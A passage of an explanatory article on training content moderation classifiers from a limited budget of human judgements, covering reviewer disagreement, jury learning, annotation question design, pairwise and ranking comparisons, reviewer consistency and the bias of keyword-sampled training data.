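# Learning content moderation preferences from a limited number of human judgements

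## Why moderation decisions are preferences that must be learned from samples

Content moderation means deciding what happens to the things people post on an online service. For each item, which can be a post, comment, image, video or advertisement, the service can leave it up, attach a warning label, show it to fewer people or only to adults, or take it down. Companies usually decide under written rules, called the policy. According to the European Commission, the European Union's Digital Services Act requires a hosting service to tell users whenever it removes or restricts their content, and why.

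Online platforms send copies of these explanations to a public register, the European Commission's *DSA Transparency Database*. In early September 2026, the register listed 3.8 billion of them from 367 platforms for the previous 180 days, or about 21 million decisions a day. Spending 30 seconds on each decision would take about 22,000 people working eight hours a day, with no days off. Platforms fully automated 43% of the decisions.

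*EU · DSA Transparency Database · Monthly · 2023*, a re-aggregation of the same records, shows that a few marketplaces dominate the total, with Google Shopping's product delistings alone running to hundreds of millions a month. The register also omits every decision to leave an item alone, which are the great majority. According to Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025), people produced hundreds of billions of items on Facebook and Instagram in one quarter, and Meta removed less than 1% of them.

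A large platform's staff cannot read everything users post, so the platform relies on a classifier, a program that estimates the probability that each item breaks the rules. The classifier can learn the rules from a sample of human judgements. A judgement is one person's answer to one question about an item or a pair of items. The person who gives it is a reviewer, and a judgement recorded as training or test data is a label.

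### The same reading, different wishes

Part of a moderation decision is factual, such as whether a photograph shows a nude adult or whether a headline is false. The rest is about what should happen once the facts are clear, and two parties who agree on the facts can still want different outcomes.

Meta and X, formerly Twitter, have had different rules for a labelled photograph of a nude adult who agreed to its publication, and a closer look at the photograph would not settle which company is right. Under its *Adult Nudity and Sexual Activity* policy, Meta removes images with visible genitalia, apart from exceptions such as medical contexts. X let users share consensual adult nudity if they labelled it properly and did not display it prominently, at least according to the copy of its policy on the US Supreme Court's website, from a case in the October 2023 term.

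Individuals differ in the same way. The best evidence comes from *Partisan conflict over content moderation is more than disagreement about facts* (Appel, Pan and Roberts, 2023), an experiment in which 1,120 American Democrats and Republicans each saw two false headlines, one favorable to each party, and were told that fact-checkers had found both false. The probability of wanting a headline removed was 0.69 among Democrats and 0.34 among Republicans. The probability of calling the removal censorship was 0.29 among Democrats and 0.65 among Republicans.

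Some respondents may not have believed the fact-checkers, since respondents rated about a fifth of the headlines as accurate anyway. But even among those who agreed that a headline was inaccurate, Democrats were nearly twice as likely as Republicans to want it removed. Party advantage explains little of this gap. Republicans gave the same answers whichever party a headline helped. Democrats' support for removal fell from 0.75 to 0.64 when the headline helped their own party, a much smaller difference than the one between the parties.

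The second analysis is weaker than the first because people who accept a fact-check may differ from those who reject it in ways the survey did not measure. But *Resolving content moderation dilemmas between free speech and harmful misinformation* (Kozyreva, Herzog, Lewandowsky and colleagues, 2023) also found that the partisan difference remained among respondents who had the facts right, using other material that included false claims about vaccines.

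Disagreement about moderation has limits. Theocharis, Kosmidis and colleagues (2026), in *Ideology and free speech values predict content moderation preferences*, showed 13,475 people in ten countries a hateful post modelled on an example from X's guidelines. About 72% wanted the platform to remove the post or suspend its author, and only 7% wanted it to do nothing. Support for removal or suspension ranged from 56.1% in the United States to 82.1% in France. Respondents had earlier placed themselves on a scale from free speech to protection from harm, and their position predicted their answer in every country. Between the 10th and 90th percentiles of that scale, the probability of wanting removal or suspension differed by 11 percentage points in Slovakia and by 30 in Sweden and the United States. The post was extreme and chosen to be unambiguous, so milder posts probably divide people more.

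When reviewers disagree because some of them misread a post, better training or a second opinion can help them agree. But when they disagree because they have different preferences, collecting more judgements only measures the split more precisely, and someone has to decide whose preference the classifier should learn.

### Whose preferences, and about what

Moderation preferences can belong to a platform, a community within it, or a single user. A platform's preferences apply to everyone who uses it, and the platform usually states them in a policy. Communities and users may have different preferences, though a user's decision normally affects only what appears on that user's screen. A violation is an item that the platform, community or user concerned would want removed or hidden, so the same item can be a violation for one of them and acceptable to another.

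Subreddits, the forums that make up Reddit, share some moderation norms and differ on others. *Hybrid Approaches to Detect Comments Violating Macro Norms on Reddit* (2019) drew on 2.8 million comments that moderators had removed from 100 subreddits. The researchers used a separate classifier for each subreddit and looked at the comments that at least 85 of the 100 classifiers would have removed. From these they identified eight norms common to most of the site, such as a norm against abusing moderators. They also found that moderators removed opposing political views about Donald Trump, which meant comments supporting him in some subreddits and comments against him in others. Two communities can therefore share a general norm and still make opposite decisions about the same comment.

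Other norms apply only in some communities. *Multilingual Content Moderation* (2023) summarises earlier research that found site-wide norms, norms shared by groups of subreddits, and norms specific to a single subreddit. Communities can also be more permissive than the site as a whole. *Measuring the Prevalence of Anti-Social Behavior in Online Communities* (2022) points to political subreddits that may tolerate inflammatory comments most other subreddits would remove.

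Jhaver and Zhang surveyed a nationally representative sample of 984 US adults in 2023 and found that respondents preferred personal moderation tools to platform-directed moderation. *Take the Power Back* (2026), which cites the survey, adds that one person's wishes can vary within the same service. For example, someone may want to filter a word out of their news feed but not their direct messages. A single filter for everybody probably serves very strict and very lenient users worst. *Who Decides What Is Harmful?* (2026) sets out to test this hypothesis with filters fitted to individuals.

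Each of these holders has preferences about both which items are violations and how bad each kind of error is. A classifier will sometimes remove an acceptable item (a false positive) and sometimes leave a violation up (a false negative). Two platforms with identical policies may weigh these errors differently. A service for children might accept many wrongful removals to avoid one missed violation, while a forum for political debate might do the opposite.

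### The problem stated formally

On a hypothetical platform, users publish 1,000,000 posts a day, of which 1,000 are violations. The platform can collect 5,000 human judgements, which at 30 seconds each take about 42 hours, roughly one person's working week. If each judgement goes to a different post, they cover 0.5% of a single day's posts. No one reviews the other 995,000, and users publish another million the next day.

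Call the pool of items X and a single item x. The platform's preference is a function f, with f(x) = 1 if the platform would want x removed and f(x) = 0 if it would want x to stay. Nobody has f in the form of a complete list or a formula. The platform can only buy judgements, each of which gives some evidence about f, usually for one item and with some chance of error. The budget is B judgements, here 5,000. Let a be the cost of removing an acceptable item and b the cost of leaving up a violation. The task is to choose which judgements to buy, and to learn from the answers an estimate g of the function f. The loss of g is

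L(g) = a × (number of items with g(x) = 1 and f(x) = 0) + b × (number of items with g(x) = 0 and f(x) = 1),

and the aim is to make its expected value low, averaging over the luck of the sample and the errors of the reviewers.

The two counts cover the whole pool, including the 99.5% of posts that no reviewer has seen, so a table of 5,000 correct answers is worth very little unless it helps predict the right decisions for other posts. A judgement about one post is informative about similar posts only to the extent that the platform wants them treated similarly, and no sample would help if the platform decided by coin toss.

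The platform also need not choose all 5,000 posts in advance. It can buy a few hundred judgements, train a first classifier, and use the results to choose which posts to have judged next. Defining f also requires specifying whose views it represents. For one user, f is that user's own view, but for a divided community, f is undefined until someone chooses a rule for combining the members' views, such as a majority vote.

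### Prevalence, precision, recall and F1

Prevalence is the share of items that are violations, which on the invented platform is 1,000 in 1,000,000, or 0.1%. Large companies often count views instead. Meta's *Prevalence* page defines the measure as the estimated percentage of views that were of violating content, because a post might reach a million people or nobody. If the average post on the invented platform gets 100 views, and the average violation gets 40 before it disappears, prevalence by views is about 0.04%, less than half the prevalence by items.

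A classifier's precision is the share of the items it flags that are violations, and its recall is the share of violations that it flags. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall), and is high only when both are high. Suppose the platform is choosing between a broad classifier, which flags 1,200 posts a day, and a narrow one, which flags 600.

| | Broad | Narrow |
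|---|---|---|
| Posts flagged | 1,200 | 600 |
| Violations among them | 800 | 560 |
| Acceptable posts removed | 400 | 40 |
| Violations left up | 200 | 440 |
| Precision | 67% | 93% |
| Recall | 80% | 56% |
| F1 | 0.73 | 0.70 |
| Loss if both errors cost 1 | 600 | 480 |
| Loss if a missed violation costs 5 | 1,400 | 2,240 |

Accuracy, the share of all posts classified correctly, would be useless here because a program that removed nothing would score 99.9%. F1 avoids this problem but does not replace the loss. The broad classifier has the higher F1, but the narrow one is better if the two errors are equally bad. The broad one is better if a missed violation is more than one and a half times as bad as a wrongful removal. Two people who agree on the right answer for all million posts could therefore reasonably pick different classifiers, because they weigh the errors differently.

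This second kind of preference may take fewer judgements to learn. *Machine Learning from Human Preferences*, a set of Stanford course materials, describes metric elicitation, in which people choose between classifiers whose error rates they know, much as in the table. In the simplest case the only unknown is the relative weight of the two errors, so each answer can halve the remaining range, and ten consistent answers narrow it about a thousandfold. No comparable shortcut exists for f, which has a value for each of a million posts, so most of the 5,000 judgements have to go towards learning it.

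Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026) reports precision of around 91% on Facebook and 92% on Instagram at the end of the first half of 2026. Meta estimates precision by reviewing samples of the content it has acted on, according to its *Precision* page. These samples exclude the violations Meta missed, so recall cannot be calculated from precision alone.

### Four difficulties

Violations are rare. The invented platform's rate of 0.1% is realistic, since Meta's report for the first half of 2026 puts prevalence by views on Facebook at 0.07–0.08% for adult nudity and sexual activity and 0.20–0.21% for violent and graphic content. If the platform used its whole budget on posts drawn at random, it would expect to find five violations and 4,995 acceptable posts. Five examples are far too few to teach a classifier to recognize the many kinds of violation.

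Reviewers disagree with one another and change their minds, and their decisions also depend on their training. Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) shows the measured prevalence of adult nudity and sexual activity on Instagram rising from 0.06–0.07% to 0.09–0.11% within a quarter. Meta attributes the apparent increase to changes in reviewer training and review workflows, which would mean that much of it came from changes in labelling rather than in the content itself.

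Judgements cost money, and some distress the reviewers, who have to look at violent and abusive material. Checking the judgements uses up the budget faster. When Meta measures prevalence, it may have two people review a sample and a third break ties. On the invented platform, collecting two judgements per post would cut coverage from 5,000 posts to 2,500, and any ties would reduce it further.

Content, preferences and rules keep changing. Meta attributes the rise in violent content on Facebook in the first half of 2026 to real-world events, and in the same year it began to deploy more advanced AI systems in enforcement. What people want can change too. Appel and colleagues cite a study by Lindner and Nosek, about fifteen years older than their own, in which Democrats were more protective of free speech than Republicans. Policies can change faster than opinions, and Google made 35 policy updates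 in one year, according to its *2025 Ads Safety Report*. If the invented platform uses all 5,000 of its judgements and then rewrites its rule on nudity, some of its existing labels will be wrong, and it will have to find out which.

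## Choosing who judges and what they are asked

Before the invented platform collects any judgements, it has to choose its reviewers and the question they will answer. Both choices change the labels. A strict reviewer and a lenient one can give opposite answers about the same post, and people asked whether a post contains a forbidden feature answer differently from people asked whether it breaks the rule.

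### How far reviewers differ

In *Designing Toxic Content Classification for a Diversity of Perspectives*, Kumar, Kelley and colleagues (2021) had 17,280 Americans rate 107,620 comments from Twitter, Reddit and 4chan. Five people rated each comment on a five-point scale from "not at all toxic" to "extremely toxic". All five gave the same rating to only 15% of the comments. Ordinary posts would probably divide people less, because the researchers collected extra comments from the score ranges where pilot participants had disagreed most.

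The survey also asked about people's backgrounds and experiences, and the researchers estimated how each one changed the odds of rating a random comment at least "moderately toxic", with the others held constant. The last column below converts these changes in odds into probabilities, assuming for illustration that a comparison person would give that rating to 20% of comments.

| Reviewer | Compared with | Odds multiplied by | Would flag |
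|---|---|---|---|
| Religion very important | Religion not important | 1.84 | 32% |
| LGBTQ+ | Not LGBTQ+ | 1.64 | 29% |
| Has been a target of toxic content | Has not | 1.48 | 27% |
| Parent | Not a parent | 1.33 | 25% |
| Racial or ethnic minority | Not a minority | 1.13 | 22% |
| Has witnessed toxic content | Has not | 0.78 | 16% |

Men and women did not differ significantly, and political affiliation mattered little. The two rows on experience are the most interesting for a platform. People who had been attacked flagged more, while people who had watched others being attacked flagged less. Kumar and colleagues suggest that the witnesses may have become desensitized. If so, professional reviewers, who read abuse all day, may be more lenient than the users they stand in for. The survey can't show whether the witnesses became desensitized, because it didn't follow anyone over time.

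### Choosing a jury

A classifier trained on majority votes learns the views of whoever happened to supply most of the labels. Gordon, Patel and colleagues (2022), in *Jury Learning*, proposed a model that predicts how each reviewer would rate a new comment, so that the platform can openly choose which reviewers count. They trained it on the ratings from Kumar and colleagues' survey. Even after they reduced the five-point scale to toxic or not toxic, two reviewers of the same comment disagreed 35.9% of the time.

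The model works much like a film service that predicts how a customer will rate a film. It takes in the text of the comment, the identity of the reviewer and the groups the reviewer belongs to. Nobody has rated the new comment yet, so the model has to rely on how the reviewer, and people like them, rated similar comments. It reaches a verdict in five steps:

1. The platform describes who should fill each of twelve seats. A description can be broad, such as "a woman", or narrow, such as "a Black LGBTQ+ woman".
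2. The model predicts the rating, from 0 to 4, that every reviewer in the dataset would give the comment.
3. The program draws twelve reviewers at random who fit the descriptions and averages their predicted ratings.
4. It repeats the draw until it has 100 juries and 100 averages.
5. The median of those averages is the verdict. A median of 1 ("slightly toxic") or more counts as toxic.

Suppose that in one draw the model predicts four ratings of 0, four of 1, three of 2 and one of 3. This jury's average is 13/12, or about 1.08, which is just over the threshold. If 85 of the 100 juries are over the threshold, the verdict is "toxic", and the other 15 show how much the result depends on who is on the jury. Taking the median limits the effect of a few badly predicted jurors, but not of a mistake the model makes about nearly everyone.

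When predicting one person's rating of a comment it had not seen, the jury model was off by 0.61 points on average, compared with 0.90 for an ordinary classifier that makes one prediction for everybody. The ordinary classifier did worst for Black reviewers, with an average error of 1.12 points, compared with 0.65 for the jury model. Both models were more accurate at predicting the average of several people's ratings. On 550 comments that ten people had rated, the jury model missed the average by 0.27 points and the ordinary classifier by 0.41.

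Gordon and colleagues also asked moderators from Discord and Reddit to design juries for a hypothetical platform. The 16 juries they could analyse had 2.9 times as many non-white members as the original pool of reviewers, and on average they reversed 13.6% of the ordinary classifier's decisions. The 13.6% figure probably overstates the effect of the moderators' choices, because the comparison changed both the jury and the model. Some decisions would likely have flipped even with a jury that mirrored the original pool.

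Using a jury doesn't make the underlying decision less political, since someone still has to choose the jurors. Gordon and colleagues acknowledge that a platform could leave out a group that matters, or pick racist jurors and get a racist classifier. They recommend publishing the jury's composition so that people can contest it. Their software can also search for the smallest change to a jury that would reverse its verdict, which would give objectors something specific to dispute.

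A more practical obstacle is that a small pool of reviewers may include very few people from some groups. If each reviewer on the invented platform judged 20 posts, as most people in the survey did, 5,000 judgements would come from 250 reviewers. About 1% of the survey's participants were non-binary, and the same share of 250 reviewers would be two or three people. A jury with several seats for non-binary members would have to fill them with the same two or three people, and the model would be trained on only 20 judgements from each.

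### What group membership predicts

Jury seats are usually described by demographic group, but a person's group is a poor predictor of what they think. *Jury Learning* gave an early sign of this. When Gordon and colleagues removed the reviewers' identities and kept only their groups, the average error rose from 0.61 to 0.81, most of the way to the ordinary classifier's 0.90.

Later work found demographics less useful. Orlikowski, Pei and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Demographics*, trained a language model on 147,297 ratings by 2,614 people, on tasks such as judging how offensive or polite a text is. When the training data included some of a person's ratings, adding their age, gender, race and education improved the model's predictions, but adding an identification number improved them much more. For people whose ratings were not in the training data, neither helped noticeably. The demographic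 details had mainly helped with people whose combination of traits was unique in the data, so the model was probably using the combination to identify them.

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Anatomy of Socio-Demographics in Pluralistic Offensiveness Modeling*, measured the effect of demographics on offensiveness labels in three datasets. No single demographic trait explained more than 6.2% of the variation in how people labelled the same text. Two people from the same group agreed at most 3.1 percentage points more often than two people from different groups.

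But the same paper gives the best defence of juries. A person's judgement can be treated as the sum of the general view of the text, a shift typical of their group, and a personal remainder. The remainder is large and demographic traits can't predict it, so knowing someone's group helps little in predicting their individual judgement. Averaging over n people divides the variance of the remainder by n, or by twelve for a jury of twelve, but leaves the group shift unchanged. Wang and colleagues found this pattern. Demographic details barely helped to predict individuals, but when language models without special training estimated the share of all reviewers who would find a text offensive, the details cut the mean squared error from 0.191 to as little as 0.128.

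*Modeling Human Perspectives with Socio-Demographic Representations* (2026), by contrast, reports that rich combinations of traits contribute substantially to explaining how people label, even where single traits don't. That may be right, but a richer combination also comes closer to identifying one person, the problem Orlikowski and colleagues described, so a convincing test needs people whose ratings the model has never seen.

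For a platform with a small budget, demographic details seem most useful for checking who is missing from the reviewer pool. To predict what a particular reviewer will say, the platform needs some of that reviewer's own judgements. How many reviewers should see each post depends on the budget.

### Applying a policy or giving an opinion

Suppose the invented platform's rule 4 bans insults against other users, and someone has replied to a post by calling its author a clown. A reviewer could face any of four questions about the reply:

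- Does this break rule 4?
- Do you want to see this?
- How severe is it, from 1 to 5?
- Which is worse, this reply or that one?

The first question asks the reviewer to apply somebody else's standard, and the second asks for the reviewer's own. In *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks*, Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2021) call these approaches prescriptive and descriptive, and argue that anyone who collects labels should pick one. If the instructions don't specify which, some reviewers will apply the rule and others their own standard, and the labels will represent neither the rule nor the reviewers' views.

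They tested the difference on 200 Twitter posts with 60 people in three groups of 20. One group answered whether they personally felt that a post was hateful. The second group decided whether it met the criteria for hate speech, using detailed guidelines. The third got the same question as the second but only a short definition. The table gives the average agreement between two members of a group, and Fleiss' kappa, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

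| Group | Agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Own feeling | 73.9% | 0.20 |
| Criteria with detailed guidelines | 93.7% | 0.78 |
| Criteria with a short definition | 72.5% | 0.15 |

People who were told to apply criteria but given only a short definition disagreed as much as people giving their own opinions, and about much the same posts. A platform that asks "does this break rule 4?" therefore has to give people a rule detailed enough to answer the question and time to read it.

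Kappa matters more than raw agreement when violations are rare. *Tackling Hate Speech in Low-resource Languages with Context Experts* (2023) gives the example of two reviewers who label 100 posts, one of which is hateful. If one reviewer spots it and the other marks everything acceptable, they agree on 99% of the posts, yet their kappa is 0.

Reviewers can agree closely even when the guidelines are bad. If rule 4 doesn't match what the platform wants, careful reviewers will repeat the mistake 5,000 times. When reviewers apply a policy, disagreement signals that someone has misread the guidelines or that the guidelines have a gap, and the platform can fix either. When reviewers give their own views, disagreement may be what the platform wanted to measure, but the platform can't easily tell a sincere minority view from a careless click.

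"Do you want to see this?" is the right question for a filter that affects only the person answering, but it is a worse guide to what a platform should remove. Kumar and colleagues asked people both whether they wanted to see a comment and whether it should be allowed online. Participants would have allowed about 30% of the comments they didn't want to see. And 30% of participants would not have removed any comment they were shown, including some who had rated a comment "extremely toxic". A platform that treated "I don't want to see this" as a vote for removal would therefore take down many posts that its reviewers would allow.

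Changing a single word in the question can also change what judges look for. Before their main survey, Kumar and colleagues asked separate groups how they decide whether a comment is "hateful", "offensive" or "toxic". About 21% of those asked about "offensive" mentioned profanity, compared with 12% of those asked about "hateful". Around a tenth thought "toxic" covered off-topic or unconstructive comments, while nobody said this about "hateful". The researchers chose "toxic" because people read it most broadly, which suited a survey of everything people object to, but a platform with a narrow rule would want a narrower word.

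Reviewers who agree on a verdict may still disagree on the reason. The survey let reviewers tick categories such as insult, threat and profanity. Among the comments that all five reviewers considered toxic, all five ticked the same categories only 0.4% of the time. So a platform that needs to know which rule a post broke will have to define its categories as carefully as its rules.

### Asking about facts and asking about violations

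Balagopalan, Madras and colleagues (2023), in *Judging facts, judging norms*, tested replacing judges' opinions with answers to factual questions and found that this flags too many violations. A platform using this approach would ask judges whether a reply contains an insult and whether the insult is aimed at a user, rather than whether the reply breaks rule 4, and a program would combine the answers.

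Researchers invented four simple codes: a dress code, a school meal policy, a building's dog rules, and guidelines for an online forum. Each code banned three features, such as high sugar content in a meal. For each code, they took 2,000 images or comments and had two groups of 20 people judge each one. One group said whether each feature was present, without seeing any rule, and the researchers counted an item as a violation if a person ticked at least one feature. The other group read the rule and said whether the item broke it.

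In all four settings, people were less likely to find a violation when asked about it directly than when asked only about the features, so judging a violation involves more than spotting features. The average gap was under 8 percentage points for clothing and forum comments, and between 15 and 20 points for meals and dogs. People who had read the rule also reported 11 of the 12 features less often. Perhaps they were reluctant to call a skirt "short" once they knew that someone would be in trouble for it.

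Lack of context explains little of this difference. The results still differed from the direct judgements when the researchers told people checking features what the judgement was about, for example that the clothes were for an office or a school. Classifiers trained on the feature labels had the same bias and found more violations than people did.

The forum comments are the closest of the four to content moderation, but showed one of the smaller effects. Only 3.5% of them got significantly different verdicts under the two methods, compared with 37.8% of the meals. The extra context raised the figure for comments to about 10%. Most posts are clear-cut and would get the same verdict either way. But small biases matter when violations are rare. If factual questions led the invented platform to misclassify even 0.1% of its acceptable posts, it would wrongly remove about 1,000 posts a day, as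 many as there are real violations.

Factual questions are still useful because they show why a reviewer reached a verdict and where a rule is unclear. It seems sensible for a platform to follow the order used in the direct condition, asking for the verdict first and then which features justify it.

### Severity scores

A yes-or-no answer puts a death threat and a mild insult in the same category. A score from 1 to 5 separates them, which helps a platform decide which posts to deal with first. But people use scales differently. One reviewer's 3 may be another's 4, and some reviewers never give a 5.

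People also differ in where they draw the line, even on yes-or-no questions. In *Automatic Evaluation of Mental Health Stigma in Online Communication* (2026), a new reviewer joined two experienced ones for the third round of labelling. The new reviewer found stigma in 66.7% of the items, while the other two found it in 30.0% and 24.7%, so the average of such labels depends mostly on who did the labelling.

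A severity scale doesn't determine which scores should lead to removal, either. Kumar and colleagues counted a comment as toxic if its median rating was "moderately toxic" or higher. Gordon and colleagues used the same ratings but set the threshold at "slightly toxic", which is also defensible.

### Comparing two posts

Asking judges which of two replies is worse avoids the problem that each judge has a personal scale. Given a threat and a joke, a strict reviewer and a lenient one may disagree about whether either should be removed but still agree that the threat is worse.

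The usual way to turn such answers into scores is the Bradley–Terry model. It gives every post a severity score s and assumes that the probability of a reviewer picking post A as worse than post B depends only on the difference between their scores:

P(A over B) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(s_A − s_B))

Suppose a threat has a score of 2, an insult 1 and a rude joke 0. The model predicts that reviewers will call the threat worse than the insult 73% of the time and worse than the joke 88% of the time. If two posts have equal scores, it predicts an even split. In practice, the platform estimates the scores from reviewers' answers. If 73 of 100 reviewers call the threat worse than the insult, the estimated difference in scores is ln(73 ÷ 27), or about 1.

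With only 5,000 judgements, the platform can't compare every post with many others. It can instead use a model that computes each post's score from its content, and adjust the model until its predictions fit the comparisons. The model can then score posts that nobody has compared.

Some pairs of posts are much more informative than others. Stanford's course materials measure the information in one comparison by p × (1 − p), where p is the probability that the reviewer picks the first post, multiplied by a term for how much the two posts differ in content. The value of p × (1 − p) is 0.25 for an even split but only about 0.01 when 99% of reviewers would give the same answer, so asking whether a death threat is worse than a holiday photo adds almost no information. The best pairs are those where the model is unsure but a person can answer clearly, because the answer is mostly noise if the person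 can't decide either.

Comparisons can put a million posts in perfect order without showing whether the platform would want to remove half of them or none, because adding 10 to every score in the formula leaves all the differences, and so all the probabilities, unchanged. The platform needs another way to find the line between posts to keep and posts to remove. If it has sorted 100 posts from mildest to worst, seven consistent answers to "does this break rule 4?" are enough to locate the line, because each answer halves the remaining possibilities.

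The model also assumes that one ranking underlies all the reviewers' answers. If half the reviewers always think that a religious insult is worse than a sexual one, and the other half always think the reverse, the answers split evenly and the two posts get equal scores, as they would if everyone found them equally bad. To tell these cases apart, a platform needs to record who gave each answer.

Comparisons also take longer because the reviewer has to read two posts. If the platform paired posts at random, only about one pair in 500 would contain a violation, and the rest would only show which permitted posts reviewers like least.

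### Ranking several posts at once

A reviewer can compare more than two posts and, at the same time, mark the line between those that should come down and those that should stay up, which ordinary comparisons don't show. Martín-Urcelay, Lee and colleagues (2026) studied two such questions in *Beyond Labels*. In a selection question, the reviewer picks the highest or lowest item from a small set and labels it. In a ranking question, the reviewer orders the whole set and marks the last item that belongs to the positive class. For moderation, that would mean sorting four posts from worst to mildest and marking the last one that should come down.

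Information theorists measure the content of an answer in bits. A yes-or-no answer carries at most one bit. Picking one of four items and labelling it has eight possible outcomes, or three bits. Four items can stand in 24 orders, with five places for the line, which makes 120 outcomes, or 6.9 bits. (The paper prints 4.3 bits for this case, which doesn't fit its own formula.)

The researchers tried the questions on a simple task, learning which words have positive associations and which have negative ones. They simulated the answers from existing ratings of the words and timed real people to find out how long each kind of question takes. The last row of the table is the product of the two rows above it.

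| | Label one word | Select from four and label | Rank four and mark the line |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most information per answer | 1 bit | 3 bits | 6.9 bits |
| Expected time per answer | 4.4 seconds | 6.5 seconds | 17.3 seconds |
| Answers needed for 75% accuracy | 1,310 | 468 | 191 |
| Total time | 95 minutes | 51 minutes | 55 minutes |

Ranking cut the number of answers by 85% but the total time by only about 42%, slightly less than selection did. Larger rankings did better in the researchers' calculations. When they chose the question and set size that gave the most information per second, which was ranking ten words at a time, learning took at least 57% less time than with labels alone.

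Ranking four words took about as long as labelling four words separately, and it produced both the four labels and their order. If this held for posts, the invented platform could replace its 5,000 separate labels with 1,250 rankings of four posts and also learn the order within each set, in about the same time.

The advantage of ranking over labelling may not hold fully for offensive posts. People take in a word at a glance, but they have to read four posts and keep them in mind while sorting them. The simulation also did not account for reviewers getting tired. In simulated judgements of how beautiful landscape photographs are, ranking again needed far fewer answers than labelling, but the researchers did not test offensive posts. A platform could check by timing a few dozen rankings before committing its budget.

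### When one reviewer changes their mind

A reviewer's answers may depend on what they have just read and how many posts they have labelled, though all of these methods treat the answers as fairly stable. A reviewer may let a mild insult pass after reading ten threats but flag it after reading ten recipes. They may also start with only a vague idea of what counts as an insult and work out the details while labelling, so that their first hundred labels no longer match the clearer standard they have by the five-hundredth post.

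In *Structured Labeling for Facilitating Concept Evolution in Machine Learning*, Kulesza, Amershi and colleagues (2014) call this second process concept evolution. They argue that it is a normal part of labelling and that labelling tools should allow for it. For example, a platform could let reviewers sort doubtful posts into named groups and return to each group as a whole once they have decided how to handle it.

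There is little evidence from moderation itself, because researchers have usually checked whether reviewers agree with each other, not whether they agree with themselves. *An Information Retrieval Approach to Building Datasets for Hate Speech Detection* (2021) says its authors knew of no earlier work on labelling hate speech that used self-consistency checks. *Tackling Hate Speech in Low-resource Languages with Context Experts* provides some indirect evidence. Reviewers from Myanmar labelled posts in pairs over four rounds, and average agreement rose from 68.75% to 93%. At least some reviewers had probably changed their standards along the way, which would make their earliest labels the least reliable. But agreement between two people can't show which of them changed, and the later posts may have been easier.

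The direct test of a reviewer's consistency is to show them some of the same posts again, several days later so that they don't just remember their answers. On the invented platform, 200 repeats would take 100 minutes, or 4% of the budget. The repeats should be borderline posts, because nearly everyone is consistent on easy ones such as holiday photos. If the reviewer gives the same answer on 170 of the 200, their consistency on borderline posts is about 85%, give or take 5 points. If the changes are random slips, equally likely on either occasion, each answer has about an 8% chance of being wrong.

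The direction of the changes matters as much as their number. If 15 of the 30 changed answers went from "remove" to "keep" and 15 went the other way, the reviewer is probably unsure about these posts, and second opinions will help. If 27 of the 30 went from "remove" to "keep", the reviewer has become more lenient, and someone has to decide which standard to apply. Unstable answers do more harm when a program uses them to choose the next posts to judge, because an early mistake can lead it to choose less useful posts.

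Several precautions take very little effort. The platform can shuffle the posts separately for each reviewer, so that the same insult doesn't always follow the same threat. It can begin with practice posts and discard those labels, and keep a few settled examples on the screen for reference. Reviewers should also be able to mark a post as undecided and to change earlier answers. When a reviewer changes an answer, the software can bring up similar posts that the same person labelled before, so that someone who changes their mind about one clown joke can reconsider the others.

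## Finding the first examples of rare violations

A classifier needs examples of violations to learn to recognize them, but the hypothetical platform would find only about 5 if it used its whole budget on random posts. If a fifth of all violations are threats, the platform would have a 37% chance of finding none. At that rate, finding 100 violations would take about 100,000 judgements, or 833 hours, which is 20 times the budget.

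For *NaijaHate*, Tonneau, Quinta de Castro and colleagues (2024) had three people label each of 30,000 random Nigerian tweets and found 49 hateful ones, or one for about every 1,800 judgements. Violations are more common on some platforms. In *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?*, Majumdar, Paul and colleagues (2026) checked 1,000 random Bluesky posts against the platform's rules and judged 27 unsafe.

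Selecting the posts the classifier is least sure about doesn't reliably find the first examples of a rare violation, because a classifier trained without any examples of threats, for instance, can confidently classify a threat as acceptable.

The first example is also far more useful than later ones. Suppose the million posts were in a line, with the 1,000 violations side by side. A reviewer who checked every thousandth post might need 1,000 judgements to find a violation. They could then find both ends of the stretch with about 20 more judgements, by repeatedly halving the range where each end could be. Beygelzimer, Hsu and colleagues showed in *Search Improves Label for Active Learning* (2016) that on some problems, letting people search for examples as well as label them exponentially reduces the effort needed. Real violations form many separate clusters, so a platform needs a first example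 from each one.

### Keyword search

The simplest substitute for random sampling is to search for words that violations often contain. Tonneau and colleagues searched for 89 words associated with hate and 45 names of frequently targeted groups. About a third of the 1,607 tweets they selected this way were hateful, roughly 200 times the rate in their random sample. But about 94% of the hateful tweets in the random sample contained none of the keywords.

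It is hard to predict what a keyword will leave out. *Active Learning for Finding a Needle in a Haystack* (Silcock and Löwe, 2026) gives the example of searching for news about contraception. "The pill" is too ambiguous. "Birth control" looks precise, but articles that use the phrase lean heavily towards Catholic perspectives.

Suppose the invented platform searches for "clown", which appears in 400 posts a day. Reviewers judge all 400 in 200 minutes and find 80 insults, while the rest are about circuses and children's parties. The platform adds 400 random posts without the word, all acceptable, and trains a classifier on the 800. Every violation in the training data contains "clown", so the classifier learns that posts without the word are safe. It also picks up a few phrases that separate insults from circus reviews, such as "you absolute". The next day's results might look like this:

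| Violations | Number | Caught |
|---|---|---|
| Insults with "clown" | 80 | 72 |
| Other insults | 220 | 33 |
| Threats, sexual harassment and religious abuse | 700 | 7 |
| All violations | 1,000 | 112 |

The classifier catches 90% of the clown insults but only 11% of all violations. Testing it on clown posts held back from training would show a recall of 90% and would not reveal the other violations it misses.

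Silcock and Löwe measured this effect with real comments. They started with 50 examples of religious hate speech, all against Muslims, and 50 other comments, then added labels for 1,000 random comments. The classifier trained on these found 49% of the hate speech against Muslims and 17% of the hate speech against other religions. In a similar test with news articles, the gap was smaller (78% and 56%). Using the classifier to help choose the extra comments raised the 17% figure with some methods and lowered it with others.

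### How keyword samples misled researchers

Researchers long trained and tested abuse classifiers on posts found by keyword search without noticing how much this raised their scores. In *Detection of Abusive Language*, Wiegand, Ruppenhofer and Kleinbauer (2019) examined six datasets, including a popular one of about 16,000 tweets that Waseem and Hovy had collected using search terms. Many of its sexist tweets were about women commentating on football, so the words most strongly linked to abuse included "commentator", "football" and "announcer". They trained a classifier on this dataset and tested it on 500 other tweets that mentioned football or sport. It flagged 70% of them as abusive, though at most 5% were.

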